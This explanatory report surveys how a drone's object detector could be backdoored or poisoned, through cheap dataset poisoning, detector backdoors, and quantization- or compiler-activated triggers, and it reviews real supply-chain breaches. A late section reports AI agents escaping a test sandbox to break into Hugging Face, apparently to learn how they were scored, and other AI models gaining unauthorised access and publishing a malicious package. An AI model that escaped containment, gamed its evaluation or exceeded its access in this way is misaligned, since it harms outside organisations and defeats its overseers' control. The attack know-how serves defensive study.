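Someone outside the company that trains a model can still alter some datasets cheaply. The largest image collections are mostly lists of web addresses with captions, because hosting hundreds of millions of pictures would be expensive and raise copyright problems. Each user therefore downloads the pictures from the original addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that some of these addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Anyone can buy an expired domain and put a different picture at the old address, and later users will download it with the original caption.

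They calculated that $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 408 million captioned images. For $1,000, the share rose to at least 0.05 per cent, or about 200,000 images. Older collections tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. Collecting the images for COYO-700M took nearly a year, and on the day of its release 0.1 per cent of them were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

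Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and counted the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their servers returned only a "not found" message. They then tested the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, one in 400,000, and training a model that matches images to text. The attack succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts to make the model misclassify a particular picture, and in more than 90 per cent of attempts to make an image filter flag a chosen picture as indecent.

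These results concern individual pictures that the attacker picked beforehand, not a trigger that works on any truck, and the model wasn't an object detector. A detection dataset is also harder to attack in this way, because the boxes drawn on the original picture would no longer fit its replacement. COCO has only about 118,000 training images, few enough for its publisher to distribute the pictures themselves rather than links to them. The Plover's maker would be more exposed if it switched to a detector built on a large image-text model, which would probably have been trained on pictures from the open web.

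Nobody is known to have used this attack. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content, and found one, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. The defence is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each picture, so that users can reject any that have changed. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets began publishing hashes, but three datasets released later did not include them. Users who check hashes will also reject pictures that a website has merely resized.

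The same paper describes a second attack that needs only a few minutes' access. Developers train models on scheduled snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. A labelling contractor that exports its work at a fixed hour could have the same weakness, even if a supervisor corrects every bad label the next morning.

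### Boxes instead of a single label

A classifier gives one label for a whole picture, while a detector gives a list of labelled boxes, so an attacker has more ways to corrupt a detector's output. The traffic-sign experiment in *BadNets* already used a detector, Faster R-CNN, which Gu and colleagues trained on 8,612 pictures of American roads. When a stop sign carried a small sticker, their three backdoored versions labelled it a speed-limit sign in 90 to 94 per cent of cases. But the attack changed only the sign's label, not the position of its box.

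BadDet, a 2022 paper by Chan and colleagues, set out a fuller list of aims for attacks on object detectors. A trigger can make an object vanish from the output, so the Plover's operator would see an empty road, or change the object's label, so a truck would be marked as a car. It can also change the labels of all the objects in the picture, so a whole convoy would be marked as cars, or make the detector report an object that isn't there, such as a truck in a bare field.

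Making an object vanish is difficult because a detector makes many overlapping predictions for it. During training, Faster R-CNN and another detector, FCOS, match several of these predictions to the same object. In use, software keeps the most confident box and discards others that largely overlap it. If the backdoor suppresses only the best prediction, the next best replaces it and the object is still detected, so the attacker has to suppress all of them together.

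*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) explains why altering the training data alone often fails to plant such a fault. To make a truck vanish, the model must learn that a truck with the trigger is background. Every picture already produces a vast number of background predictions, so the few that involve the trigger have little influence on the weights. Giving the truck a false label instead has more influence, but in detectors that match many predictions to one object, that influence is spread across them all, and some keep the true label. The operator may then see two boxes on the same vehicle, one with the false label and one with the true label.

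### What earlier attacks got wrong

Earlier researchers often missed these failures because of how they measured success. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. When an attack was meant to change an object's label, researchers counted a success whenever the false label appeared, even if the true label was still there. Dunnett and colleagues, from the Queensland University of Technology and the Australian research agency CSIRO, retested the BadDet attack on three detectors using the COCO image dataset. The detectors reported the false label on more than 99 per cent of triggered objects, but they also still reported the true label on 45 to 76 per cent of them.

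Mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for detectors that is averaged over all classes, falls when a detector misses objects, but also when it draws duplicate boxes or phantom boxes beside an object. Some papers nevertheless took a collapse in mAP on triggered pictures as a sign that the objects had vanished. When Dunnett and colleagues checked object by object, they found that UBA, an attack from 2023, had removed 29 per cent of triggered objects on FCOS and 44 per cent on Faster R-CNN, but 98 per cent on DINO, a newer detector. Earlier papers had also tested each trigger in only one position, and some had used only one size.

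BadDet+ assumes a stronger attacker than most earlier papers do, because the attacker controls the training process as well as the data. It adds a penalty to the loss that rises when the detector confidently recognises the true class of an object bearing the trigger. The penalty applies to every prediction that overlaps the object, including spare boxes. Once the model stops predicting the true class, ordinary training pushes its prediction towards either the attacker's label or the background.

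Liu and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and the University of Turku, argue that many earlier triggers were too faint for a real camera to pick up, and that models learned to respond only when the trigger was in a familiar place, at a familiar size and angle. They assume the attacker is a malicious model provider who controls the architecture, training and weights, and publishes the model for others to download. They trained their model to respond to an everyday object wherever it appears in the picture.

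The table gives the main results, with clean accuracy taken from the attacks that make objects vanish. The two papers' mAP scores aren't comparable, because DETOUR counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half, while BadDet+ averages over that threshold and stricter ones.

| | BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues | DETOUR, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Controls the data and the training process | Provider who controls the model, training and weights |
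| Detectors | FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO; also YOLOv5 for traffic signs | DETR |
| Datasets | COCO and Mapillary traffic signs | COCO |
| Success at making objects vanish | 97 to 98% on COCO | Over 99% for one chosen class |
| Success at changing labels | 97 to 99% on COCO, with the true label remaining on 2 to 3% | 83 to 85% |
| Success at creating false objects | Not tested | Over 99% |
| Clean mAP, honest model and backdoored model | FCOS 39.2 and 38.0; Faster R-CNN 37.0 and 36.1; DINO 50.4 and 44.4 | 72.2 and 71.7 |

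### How far the two papers can be trusted

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that attackers can't reliably make objects vanish unless they influence the training procedure. If so, the labelling contractor would be much less of a worry than the model provider. Their figures support this conclusion for some detectors but not others. A simple attack that altered only the data made DINO miss 94 per cent of traffic signs carrying the trigger, and lowered clean mAP by about three points. On YOLOv5, the closest relative of the Plover's detector in either paper, the same attack had a success rate of 65 per cent when the trigger was in a fixed position and only 17 per cent when its position varied. BadDet+ had success rates of 93 per cent with a fixed trigger and 87 per cent with a varied one.

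Making YOLOv5 mislabel objects was easier than making it miss them. The original BadDet, which alters only data, succeeded at this 97 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for BadDet+. This suggests that a dishonest labeller would find it easier to turn the Plover's trucks into cars than to remove them. But the paper also reports that BadDet worked well only when more than half of the training pictures contained a triggered object, and a freelancer would struggle to hide that from a maker who looked at the data at all. One picture in 400,000 was enough on LAION-400M, largely because it takes much less altered data to change a model's answer for one known picture than to teach it a rule for any object that carries the trigger. Neither paper tested YOLO26, the current version.

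BadDet+ also lowered clean accuracy by about one point on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, and by six on DINO. According to a mathematical argument in the paper, clean outputs should stay roughly the same if the model represents the trigger separately from ordinary features. That assumption may not hold for DINO, or the retraining itself may have reduced accuracy.

The most striking result in *DETOUR* is that its backdoor worked on an average of 99.4 per cent of pictures across trigger positions all over the picture. Liu and colleagues also trained a BadNets-style backdoor, with the trigger always in the top-left corner, to hide every object of one class. It worked on 99.6 per cent of pictures with the trigger in that corner, but on an average of only 9.7 per cent across all positions. The improvement is large, but BadNets dates from 2017, and the paper didn't compare DETOUR with BadDet+. BadDet+ had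 already made 84 to 92 per cent of traffic signs vanish with the trigger at random positions on the sign, although it didn't attempt positions elsewhere in the picture.

With BadDet+, the trigger affects only the object that carries it, so each truck would need its own mark, whereas with DETOUR one object beside the road could in principle hide every truck in view. So far, Liu and colleagues have tested this only on pictures into which they inserted the trigger digitally. The paper reports ten passes through the training data in under 13 minutes on a workstation with a consumer graphics card. That seems too fast for COCO's 118,000 pictures, so some experiments may have used a smaller set.

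By Liu and colleagues' own figures, their attack, DETOUR, lowered clean mAP by an average of 2.3 points over the six aims they studied, compared with 1.2 for the BadNets-style attack. Much of DETOUR's loss came from one aim, filling the picture with false objects of random classes, which lowered it by almost eight points. They write that DETOUR preserves normal performance better than the three older attacks they tested, which is true of the average of the three but not of the BadNets-style attack.

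### Why a test set can miss a backdoor

The buyer in *BadNets* does what a careful buyer would normally do. It keeps some pictures private, measures the model's accuracy on them and accepts the model if the result meets a target. Suppose the Plover's maker has 10,000 such pictures, all clean, and an honest model gets 90 per cent of them right. Another 10,000 pictures of the same kind would give a slightly different result, just by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

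$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

or 0.3 percentage points. About 95 per cent of the time, an honest model would score between 89.4 and 90.6 per cent. If a backdoor costs 0.2 points, the expected score is 89.8 per cent, which means 20 extra mistakes in 10,000 pictures. The buyer can't tell this from chance. To make a loss of 0.2 points equal to two standard errors, the test would need 90,000 pictures.

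A small difference might show if the maker ran an honest version and a backdoored version on the same pictures, because most of the luck in choosing the pictures would cancel out. But a buyer seldom has an honest version to compare, and even two honest training runs give slightly different models. More pictures wouldn't solve the underlying problem either, which is that none of the 10,000 contains the trigger. The test therefore measures only the first term of the attacker's objective, which the attacker also wants to keep low.

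Published backdoors are often less stealthy than the one in this example. The clean traffic-sign detector that Gu and colleagues built had an average accuracy of 90.0 per cent, and the three backdoored versions scored 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2. On a test of 10,000 signs, a buyer who knew the clean model's accuracy would certainly notice the drop to 87.1 and would have reason to question the 89.3, but the third backdoored version scored higher than the clean model. Although the simple formula doesn't apply to mAP, which isn't a plain proportion of correct answers, anyone who compared the backdoored DINO with the usual score for that detector would probably notice a six-point gap.

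That check works only for well-known models on public datasets. If a supplier trains a detector specially for the Plover, there is no usual score to compare against. The supplier can advertise 87.1 per cent as the model's normal accuracy, and a buyer whose contract requires 85 per cent will accept it.

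## Would a laboratory backdoor work on a drone in flight?

Even if a backdoored detector passes the buyer's acceptance test, the backdoor may not work in flight. The Plover's maker fine-tunes the model on its own pictures and converts it for the onboard chip, and either step could damage the backdoor. The camera then has to capture the trigger clearly from a moving aircraft, and the detector has to fail for long enough to mislead the tracker or the operator. Most published attack success rates don't account for any of these conditions, because researchers usually measure them on the attacker's own copy of the model, with triggers added digitally to pictures.

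### Fine-tuning on clean pictures

When the Plover's maker fine-tunes a backdoored model, it minimises the loss on clean pictures only, which amounts to setting the attacker's $\lambda$ to zero. But training starts from the attacker's weights and usually changes them only slightly. Since no picture contains the trigger, the loss doesn't penalise the model for reacting to it. The backdoor fades only if training on clean pictures happens to change the weights it depends on.

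Dunnett and colleagues measured how much a backdoor fades when a model is fine-tuned on clean pictures. They used traffic-sign detectors with the BadDet+ backdoor, which made the detectors miss 93 to 98 per cent of marked signs, and fine-tuned them on 50 or 100 clean pictures. They repeated this ten times with different pictures, using both ordinary fine-tuning and a variant designed to settle on more stable weights. In most cases, the detectors still missed more than 40 per cent of marked signs. Backdoors that changed a sign's label also survived in most tests.

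A hundred pictures, however, is far fewer than the few thousand that the SCOUT team and the Plover's maker use. Dunnett and colleagues also kept the same classes of sign, while a drone maker often replaces the supplier's classes with its own. If the backdoor makes the model label trucks as "person" and the new model has no "person" class, the attack may stop working. But the survey by Abbasi and colleagues describes attacks that alter weights in several layers to plant backdoors that are harder to erase. The 40 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what would survive on the Plover, where more thorough retraining would probably remove more of the backdoor.

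An intruder on the maker's training server avoids the problem by altering the model after fine-tuning, which leaves only the conversion step.

### Conversion for the onboard chip

Makers often compress a model by quantization, which rounds each weight slightly so that it can be stored with fewer bits. A backdoor can survive this rounding. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) tested an ordinary backdoor on a small image classifier, and it worked on 94.9 per cent of triggered images at the full 32 bits and on more than 90 per cent at 8 bits.

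Quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to lower precision, can activate a backdoor. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), the attacker first trains a backdoored model, then retrains it until the trigger no longer works at full precision. The rounding errors in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on small devices, bring the backdoor back. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) similarly reports success rates of 9 to 29 per cent before quantization and 96 to 100 per cent after reduction to 4 bits. A buyer who inspects the full-precision model, as most would, sees a version in which the backdoor is largely inactive.

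Compilation can have the same effect without changing the number of bits. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. A compiler merges and reorders steps for speed, which changes the model's outputs by about a millionth or less. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built classifiers that amplify this difference when the trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance. After compilation with any of three standard, unmodified compilers, it worked on 97 to 100 per cent of images, while more than 99.9 per cent of clean images kept the same label.

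Chen and colleagues also tried TensorRT, the compiler that SCOUT and Scaleout use, on one small model, and the trigger worked every time. Another version of the backdoor was designed to respond to only one combination of compiler and processor. It succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on that combination and about 11 per cent of the time, roughly chance, on five others. If the Plover's maker tests a model compiled for an office computer, it could miss a fault that exists only in the model compiled for the aircraft. An ordinary backdoor, used for comparison, survived compilation without such tricks and worked 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

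The compiler-activated backdoor is more fragile. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three of their models, its success rate fell from about 100 per cent to between 5 and 24 per cent, which is above chance but of little use to an attacker. Because the Plover's maker fine-tunes before it compiles, this attack would suit an intruder inside the company better than an outside model provider.

The same paper reports that compilation alone, with no attacker involved, created triggers in 31 of 100 popular models from Hugging Face. The practical risk is smaller than this figure suggests, because the researchers searched for images on which a model was almost evenly split between two labels, so that a tiny change could change the result. The triggers were also large patterns of specific pixels, which a camera is very unlikely to record by accident.

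An attacker who controls the compiler can add a backdoor without changing the weights. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes ImpNet, an attack in which a doctored compiler adds an extra branch to the network while compiling it. Clean weights and a clean training history don't protect against this attack, and retraining doesn't help if the maker uses the same compiler again.

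All these conversion experiments used classifiers rather than object detectors, mostly on very small images. They give little reason to hope that conversion will remove an ordinary backdoor, but they don't show how often a backdoor that conversion activates would work in a YOLO model.

### How many pixels the trigger gets

From the air, the trigger may be too small to see. If a camera looks straight down from height $h$ with a field of view $\alpha$, and the detector receives a picture $W$ pixels wide, an object of length $s$ covers about

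$$p = \frac{W\,s}{2h\tan(\alpha/2)}$$

pixels. Suppose the Plover's detector receives pictures 640 pixels wide and its camera has a 60-degree field of view. From 100 metres, an eight-metre truck is about 44 pixels long and a one-metre mark on its roof is between five and six pixels wide. From 30 metres, the mark is about 18 pixels wide. A sharper camera doesn't help if the software shrinks each frame before the detector sees it, although some systems cut large frames into tiles to avoid this.

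Before designing their own attack, DETOUR, Liu and colleagues measured how a trigger's size affects its success rate. They trained a detector with a trigger 50 pixels wide in one corner of the image, inserted in two different ways. At 50 pixels, the trigger worked 76 and 87 per cent of the time. At 10 pixels, one version worked about 20 per cent of the time and the other less than 10 per cent. Enlarging the trigger to 100 pixels cut the rates to about 30 and 70 per cent. DETOUR therefore varies the trigger's size during training, but with a lower limit, because very small triggers tend to disappear as the network shrinks the image internally.

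BadDet+ has a similar limit. It made each trigger a tenth as wide as the object's shortest side and discarded any trigger smaller than four pixels. In an image from the Plover's camera, a truck 2.5 metres wide measures about 14 pixels across at 100 metres, so BadDet+ would have excluded it. The truck would be large enough only within about 35 metres. The published success rates therefore apply to objects that appear much larger than most of what a reconnaissance drone sees.

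### Edited pictures and real objects

Most backdoor research on detectors adds the trigger with image-editing software. *CIS-BA* (2025) notes that this makes attacks less relevant to the real world, and describes the field as being in its early stages.

Dunnett and colleagues did test real objects. They trained detectors on edited pictures of traffic signs, then ran them on photographs of signs carrying a physical version of the trigger. The table gives the share of these signs that the detectors missed under BadDet+, averaged over the trigger positions.

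| Detector | Edited pictures | Photographs of real marked signs |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 62% |
| DINO | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 93% | 66% |

Some of the drop may come from the change of dataset rather than the physical trigger, since the scenes also differ. Ordinary misses count as successes on this measure too, but they explain little of the attack's remaining success, at least for Faster R-CNN. An older attack on the same detector made only 0.5 per cent of the photographed signs vanish, so the detector was clearly able to detect them.

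Attacks that only alter training data were less effective at hiding real signs. The simple data-only attack hid 65 per cent of marked signs from YOLOv5 in edited pictures but only 36 per cent in photographs. Changing a label was again easier than hiding a sign. The original BadDet made YOLOv5 give the false label to 82 per cent of the photographed signs, though the model also kept the true label on 22 per cent.

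These results are for traffic signs, so they don't show what would happen when a drone views a truck from above. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports that changes in light and rain make it hard for earlier backdoors to fool a detector. It proposes training the model on the trigger under strong simulated disturbance, and reports that this keeps the attack working outdoors. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that physical triggers such as stickers, sunglasses and T-shirts work well in many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

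Blur is a particular problem on a drone. If the Plover turns at 30 degrees a second, the image moves sideways at about 320 pixels a second. An exposure of a hundredth of a second, which is plausible at dusk, then smears everything by about three pixels. A truck 44 pixels long is still recognisable, but a five-pixel mark may not be.

Most of these difficulties don't arise with a camera on a substation fence, because the camera stays still and visitors pass it at a predictable distance and angle. The results of the physical tests on signs may therefore apply better to fixed cameras than to drones.

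### From missing boxes to a lost target

Suppose the trigger works and the box around the truck disappears. The Plover's tracker can carry on for a short time by predicting the truck's position. If it drops the target after ten consecutive misses, and the detector misses the truck in each frame with probability $q$ regardless of what happened in the frame before, the chance that a given run of ten frames contains no detection is $q^{10}$:

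$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

A backdoor with a 90 per cent success rate would break the track in about 35 per cent of ten-frame runs. With a 99 per cent success rate, it would do so in about 90 per cent of them. For SCOUT's half-second limit, or about 24 frames, the same calculation gives 8 and 79 per cent respectively.

But the attacker gets more than one run of ten. The average number of frames before the first unbroken run of ten misses is

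$$\frac{1-q^{10}}{(1-q)\,q^{10}}$$

For $q = 0.9$, this is about 19 frames, or 0.6 seconds at 30 frames a second. For $q = 0.65$, which is close to the YOLOv5 result on real signs, it is about 210 frames, or seven seconds. Even a mediocre backdoor would therefore let a truck that stays marked and in view escape the tracker fairly soon.

Hiding the truck from a drone that is searching for it is harder, because a single detection may be enough to alert the operator. If the truck is in view for ten seconds, the detector has 300 frames in which to find it. If the detector has a 99 per cent chance of missing the truck in each frame, independently of the others, it would miss it in all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time.

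Frames aren't independent, though. If they were, the same formula would imply that a detector with no backdoor that missed one frame in ten would lose its target about once in twelve years of continuous flight, but real trackers lose targets whenever a car drives behind a tree. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, with the same light, angle and number of pixels on the trigger, so if the backdoor works in one, it will probably work in the next.

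In the extreme case, a 90 per cent success rate could mean that the backdoor works in every frame of nine flights and in no frame of the tenth. The chance of it working in ten consecutive frames, or in 300, would then be 90 per cent. If frames were independent, the chance for ten would be 35 per cent. A success rate averaged over unrelated photographs can't distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires video of the same object, preferably from a drone whose distance and angle change as they would on a mission.

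SCOUT's tracker is set to keep weak detections as well as strong ones, so a box that a researcher counted as missing might still hold the track. A backdoor that changes a label instead of removing a box may not alter the flight at all, because many target-following systems steer by the box's position and size and would keep following a truck labelled as a car.

### What happens once the drone reacts

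Testing a detector on stored pictures is an open-loop test, because the detector's output has no effect on the next picture. A flying drone forms a closed loop, because the output moves the aircraft and so changes what the camera captures. Nobody appears to have published a flight test of a backdoored object detector. The best evidence on closed loops comes from drones with untampered models.

Xie and colleagues, who used printed umbrellas to draw tracking drones closer, ran two kinds of physical test. The first used the team's own drone, which an operator carried instead of flying, for safety reasons. The operator moved it forward until the shrunken box had grown back to its original size, the point where the drone would have stopped in flight. From starting distances of 6 to 12 metres, every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in every trial. Only the patterns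 designed to keep shrinking the box at close range brought the drone within half a metre, and they did so in every trial.

In the second kind, each of the three commercial drones made ten real flights. From a starting distance of 12 metres, the DJI Mini 4 Pro came within 9 metres on 60 per cent of flights and within 6 metres on 30 per cent, and it never crashed. The two lighter drones normally follow at about 2 metres, and the DJI Neo crashed on 60 per cent of flights and the HoverAir on 80 per cent. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro has stricter checks on its tracking. Only one of their umbrella patterns worked on the commercial drones.

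These flights show that an error starting at the camera can pass through a commercial drone's tracker and controls and move the aircraft. They also show that open-loop scores can be misleading. On recorded video, the patterns designed for close range averaged only 54 per cent on a strict measure of how far they shrank the box. In the closed loop they succeeded every time, because each error brought the drone nearer, which made the pattern larger in the picture and the next error worse.

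A backdoor that removes a box wouldn't necessarily reinforce itself in this way. Once the box is gone, the guidance code has nothing to follow, and a drone that stops and hovers gets no closer to the trigger. A drone on a fixed route may fly towards the truck anyway, which would make the trigger clearer but also the truck itself.

Other software on the aircraft can also compensate for an error. *MAVFI* (2021) introduced computing faults into a simulated drone's perception, planning and control software. In two of its examples, a single flipped bit corrupted the planned path. The drone flew on until it met an obstacle, then planned a new route and reached its destination, but the flights took 22 and 25 per cent longer. These faults were random, whereas an attacker would choose when to cause an error. Obstacle avoidance also can't recover a target that the detector never reported.

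A backdoored Plover's behaviour would therefore depend on its mission. If it is following the truck, it loses the target and does whatever its maker programmed for that case, such as hovering. If it is searching a road, the missing box doesn't change its flight.

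## What attacks on drone makers and vision software have been recorded?

There is no known case of a backdoored detector being found in service. There are public records of more ordinary break-ins at points a detector passes through before it reaches an aircraft, such as software libraries, model hubs, training clusters and update servers. The best-documented cases involve public software that anyone could inspect. For military suppliers, many of the details come from unnamed sources, the victims or the attackers.

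### The YOLO library

In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into four releases of the Ultralytics library, which developers use to train and run YOLO models. A miner uses the victim's processor to earn digital money for someone else. The first release appeared on 4 December on the Python Package Index, the public site from which programmers install Python libraries, and stayed there for about twelve hours. Ultralytics published a replacement the next day, but it also contained the miner because the attackers had compromised the process that built the package. Two more bad releases followed on 7 December.

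The malicious code never appeared in the project's public source code. According to the Python Package Index's analysis, the attackers exploited the automated system that turns the source into a package, and they apparently uploaded the last two malicious releases with a stolen access token. The first two carried genuine records showing that Ultralytics' build system had produced them. Users discovered the attack when they noticed that the package differed from its public source.

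ReversingLabs, a software security company, put the library's total downloads at almost 60 million. That figure includes every download since the library was first released, so it gives little indication of how many people installed the four bad releases. The known harm was mostly wasted computing time, but some of the library's users on Google's Colab service reported that Google had blocked their accounts for mining.

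This is the recorded case closest to the Plover, whose maker would have been exposed if it had updated its training software on the night the malicious version was available. Code in that library runs on the training machine and can read and change the weights. The attackers used this access to run a cryptocurrency miner, which is about as conspicuous as a program can be because it keeps the processor busy. A few lines that altered the training loss would have reached the same machines without slowing them down. Comparing the package with its source would still have exposed those lines, but without a busy processor, people would have had less reason to make the comparison.

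### Model files that run code

Many models come in a Python format called pickle, which can hold code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face with working malicious code of this kind. One connected to an outside server and gave whoever ran that server control of the computer that loaded the model. JFrog thought some uploaders might be security researchers testing the platform, but argued that a real connection to an outside machine went too far for a test.

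ReversingLabs found two more malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2025. The uploaders had compressed the files in an unusual way, and Hugging Face's scanner failed to flag them. Malicious instructions at the start of each file ran before the program reached a deliberately broken section later in the file. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of the report. ReversingLabs thought they were more likely a test of the technique than an active attack.

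Protect AI, a company that scans Hugging Face's files, has reported far larger numbers. By April 2025 it had examined 4.47 million model versions and reported unsafe or suspicious contents in about 51,700 models. Most of these are probably not attacks, because such scanners flag code that could do harm, and developers sometimes include such code for legitimate reasons.

Scanners of this kind don't check for learned backdoors, so none of these findings concerns one. The fact that thousands of models were flagged doesn't imply that any of them would miss a marked truck.

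The best-known case of deliberately altered weights on a public hub was a 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. It edited an open language model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon but otherwise behave much as before, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. On a standard test, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Mithril then announced what it had done. The case shows that a hub would host such a model, but it did not involve a vision model, and Mithril had a commercial interest in publicising the result because it was developing a product to trace where models come from.

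### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but they escaped. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to the technical report it published in August.

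METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test scored them, which didn't require changing anyone else's model. The attack is not known to have produced a tampered perception model.

The incident matters to the Plover's maker because an intruder in that position could replace the weights on the genuine publisher's page. Checking the publisher's name would help the maker avoid an impostor like Mithril's, but it wouldn't reveal this replacement. To detect it, the maker would need a fingerprint of the original file from somewhere other than the hub.

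Anthropic, another AI developer, responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of outside organisations. The earliest was in April. In one incident, according to Anadolu Agency, a model published a malicious Python package that ran on 15 systems. Neither company had meant to attack anyone, so motive is a poor way to predict who might get into a software supply chain.

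### Alleged sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and accused him of maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. The company confirmed this in October, after rumours spread online. It said the interference hadn't affected its commercial products, and that claims that it had involved more than 8,000 graphics chips and cost millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated. In November, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

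The public evidence consists mainly of ByteDance's accusation. Anonymous posts added technical details that the company didn't confirm, such as malicious code inside saved model files. If the accusation is true, the attack set back other people's experiments rather than damaging a model that anyone went on to use.

That kind of sabotage is easier to notice than a backdoor, because researchers whose training runs keep failing will look for the cause, but several teams reportedly struggled for some time to explain their results. An engineer who wanted the Plover's detector to train normally and fail later would have the same access and would give colleagues much less reason to investigate.

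### Suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and Ukraine

Attackers have also reached the drone industry through the companies that supply its office software. In September 2024, the security company Trend Micro described TIDRONE, a campaign of break-ins at Taiwanese organisations, many of them in drone manufacturing. In May 2025 it linked TIDRONE to an earlier campaign, VENOM, and attributed both to a group it calls Earth Ammit, which it suspects is Chinese-speaking. Victims of the two campaigns were in Taiwan and South Korea and included military, satellite and heavy-industry companies as well as software providers.

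In VENOM, which began in 2023, the group broke into software and technology service companies, mostly with tools that anyone can download, and stole login details that could help it reach their customers. In TIDRONE, it used custom malware and concentrated on the military industry. Trend Micro noticed that several victims ran the same business-management software, which handles orders, stock and accounts, and concluded that the malware had probably arrived through the software's supplier. In other cases, the attackers spread malware with the remote-management tools that service companies use to maintain their customers' computers.

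The purpose seems to have been espionage. Once inside, the group collected passwords, switched off antivirus programs and recorded people's screens. Trend Micro didn't report any change to a drone's software or a detector. But the campaigns show that a drone maker's own precautions may not help much if its accounting supplier is careless, because people reviewing the security of a vision model are unlikely to start with that supplier.

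A group called GhostShell pretends to be a maker of interceptor drones to get into defence networks. Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026), citing the website Cyberpress, reports that the attacks began in February 2026 and mainly target Ukrainian defence and procurement bodies. Wartime buyers regularly hear from new drone companies and have good reason to open their files. The short report doesn't establish that GhostShell got into any drone's software.

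Russian manufacturers have had worse losses, if the attackers' account is right. In July 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence and two hacker groups claimed an attack on Gaskar Group, a large supplier of Russian military drones. BeyondMachines' *Ukrainian cyber attack targets Russian drone manufacturer Gaskar Group* (2025) relays their claim to have stolen 47 terabytes of technical information and disabled 46 virtual servers and more than 200 workstations. Intruders with that much access might have been able to tamper with what Gaskar was building, but disabling the servers gave up any chance of doing so unnoticed, at least on those machines.

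Longer intrusions have happened elsewhere in the defence industry. *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces*, from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, reports that people associated with Chinese intelligence had access to the systems of the largest US military shipbuilder between 2013 and 2018, having got in through its cloud provider. Most detectors are in use for less than five years, so an intruder who stayed that long inside the Plover's maker could have tampered with several generations of the model.

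### Cameras for Royal Navy boats

The evidence is weaker in the recorded hardware case. Royal Navy cameras intended for uncrewed vessels reportedly contacted an address in China, but investigators found no evidence of data theft.

The signals to China may have been innocent, since commercial network cameras often contact their manufacturer to check for updates or to let owners watch from a phone. A navy would still want to remove such cameras, because even a short message can show that a vessel is switched on and connected. Altered images are a separate problem, because a camera could change them before the detector received them without any network connection.

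### Update servers and download sites

A compromised update server gives an attacker access to equipment that has already passed its acceptance tests. Attacks through software updates predate the current wave of AI drones. In 2017, a false update to Ukrainian accounting software infected computers in at least 65 countries. The attack was attributed to Russian military intelligence. According to SWP, Russian military intelligence also hijacked a satellite company's software update on the first day of the full-scale invasion in 2022 to cut the Ukrainian military's communications.

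The same kind of attack hit Russia's drone operators in July 2025. Russian developers distribute custom firmware called "1001", which converts consumer drones for military use. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that unidentified hackers breached the servers that deliver it, displayed false messages on operators' terminals and then disabled the system. The developers said that the firmware was intact and that the risk of malicious code was "extremely low", but they advised operators to disconnect their terminals.

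These details come from the developers' side, through a Telegram channel, and the developers had an interest in reassuring soldiers. But the false messages make their account more plausible, because someone who had hidden code in the firmware would have wanted operators to keep installing it, and the message on every screen told them to stop.

On 24 July 2026, attackers came close to controlling the downloads of CubePilot, an Australian company that makes flight controllers for surveying, rescue and defence drones and supplies guidance systems to Ukraine. They took over the DNS settings that direct browsers to the company's server. SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026) explains that the attackers could then intercept traffic meant for the company and obtain valid security certificates for its sites. A customer who visited that day could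 have reached the attackers' server and seen nothing wrong in the browser.

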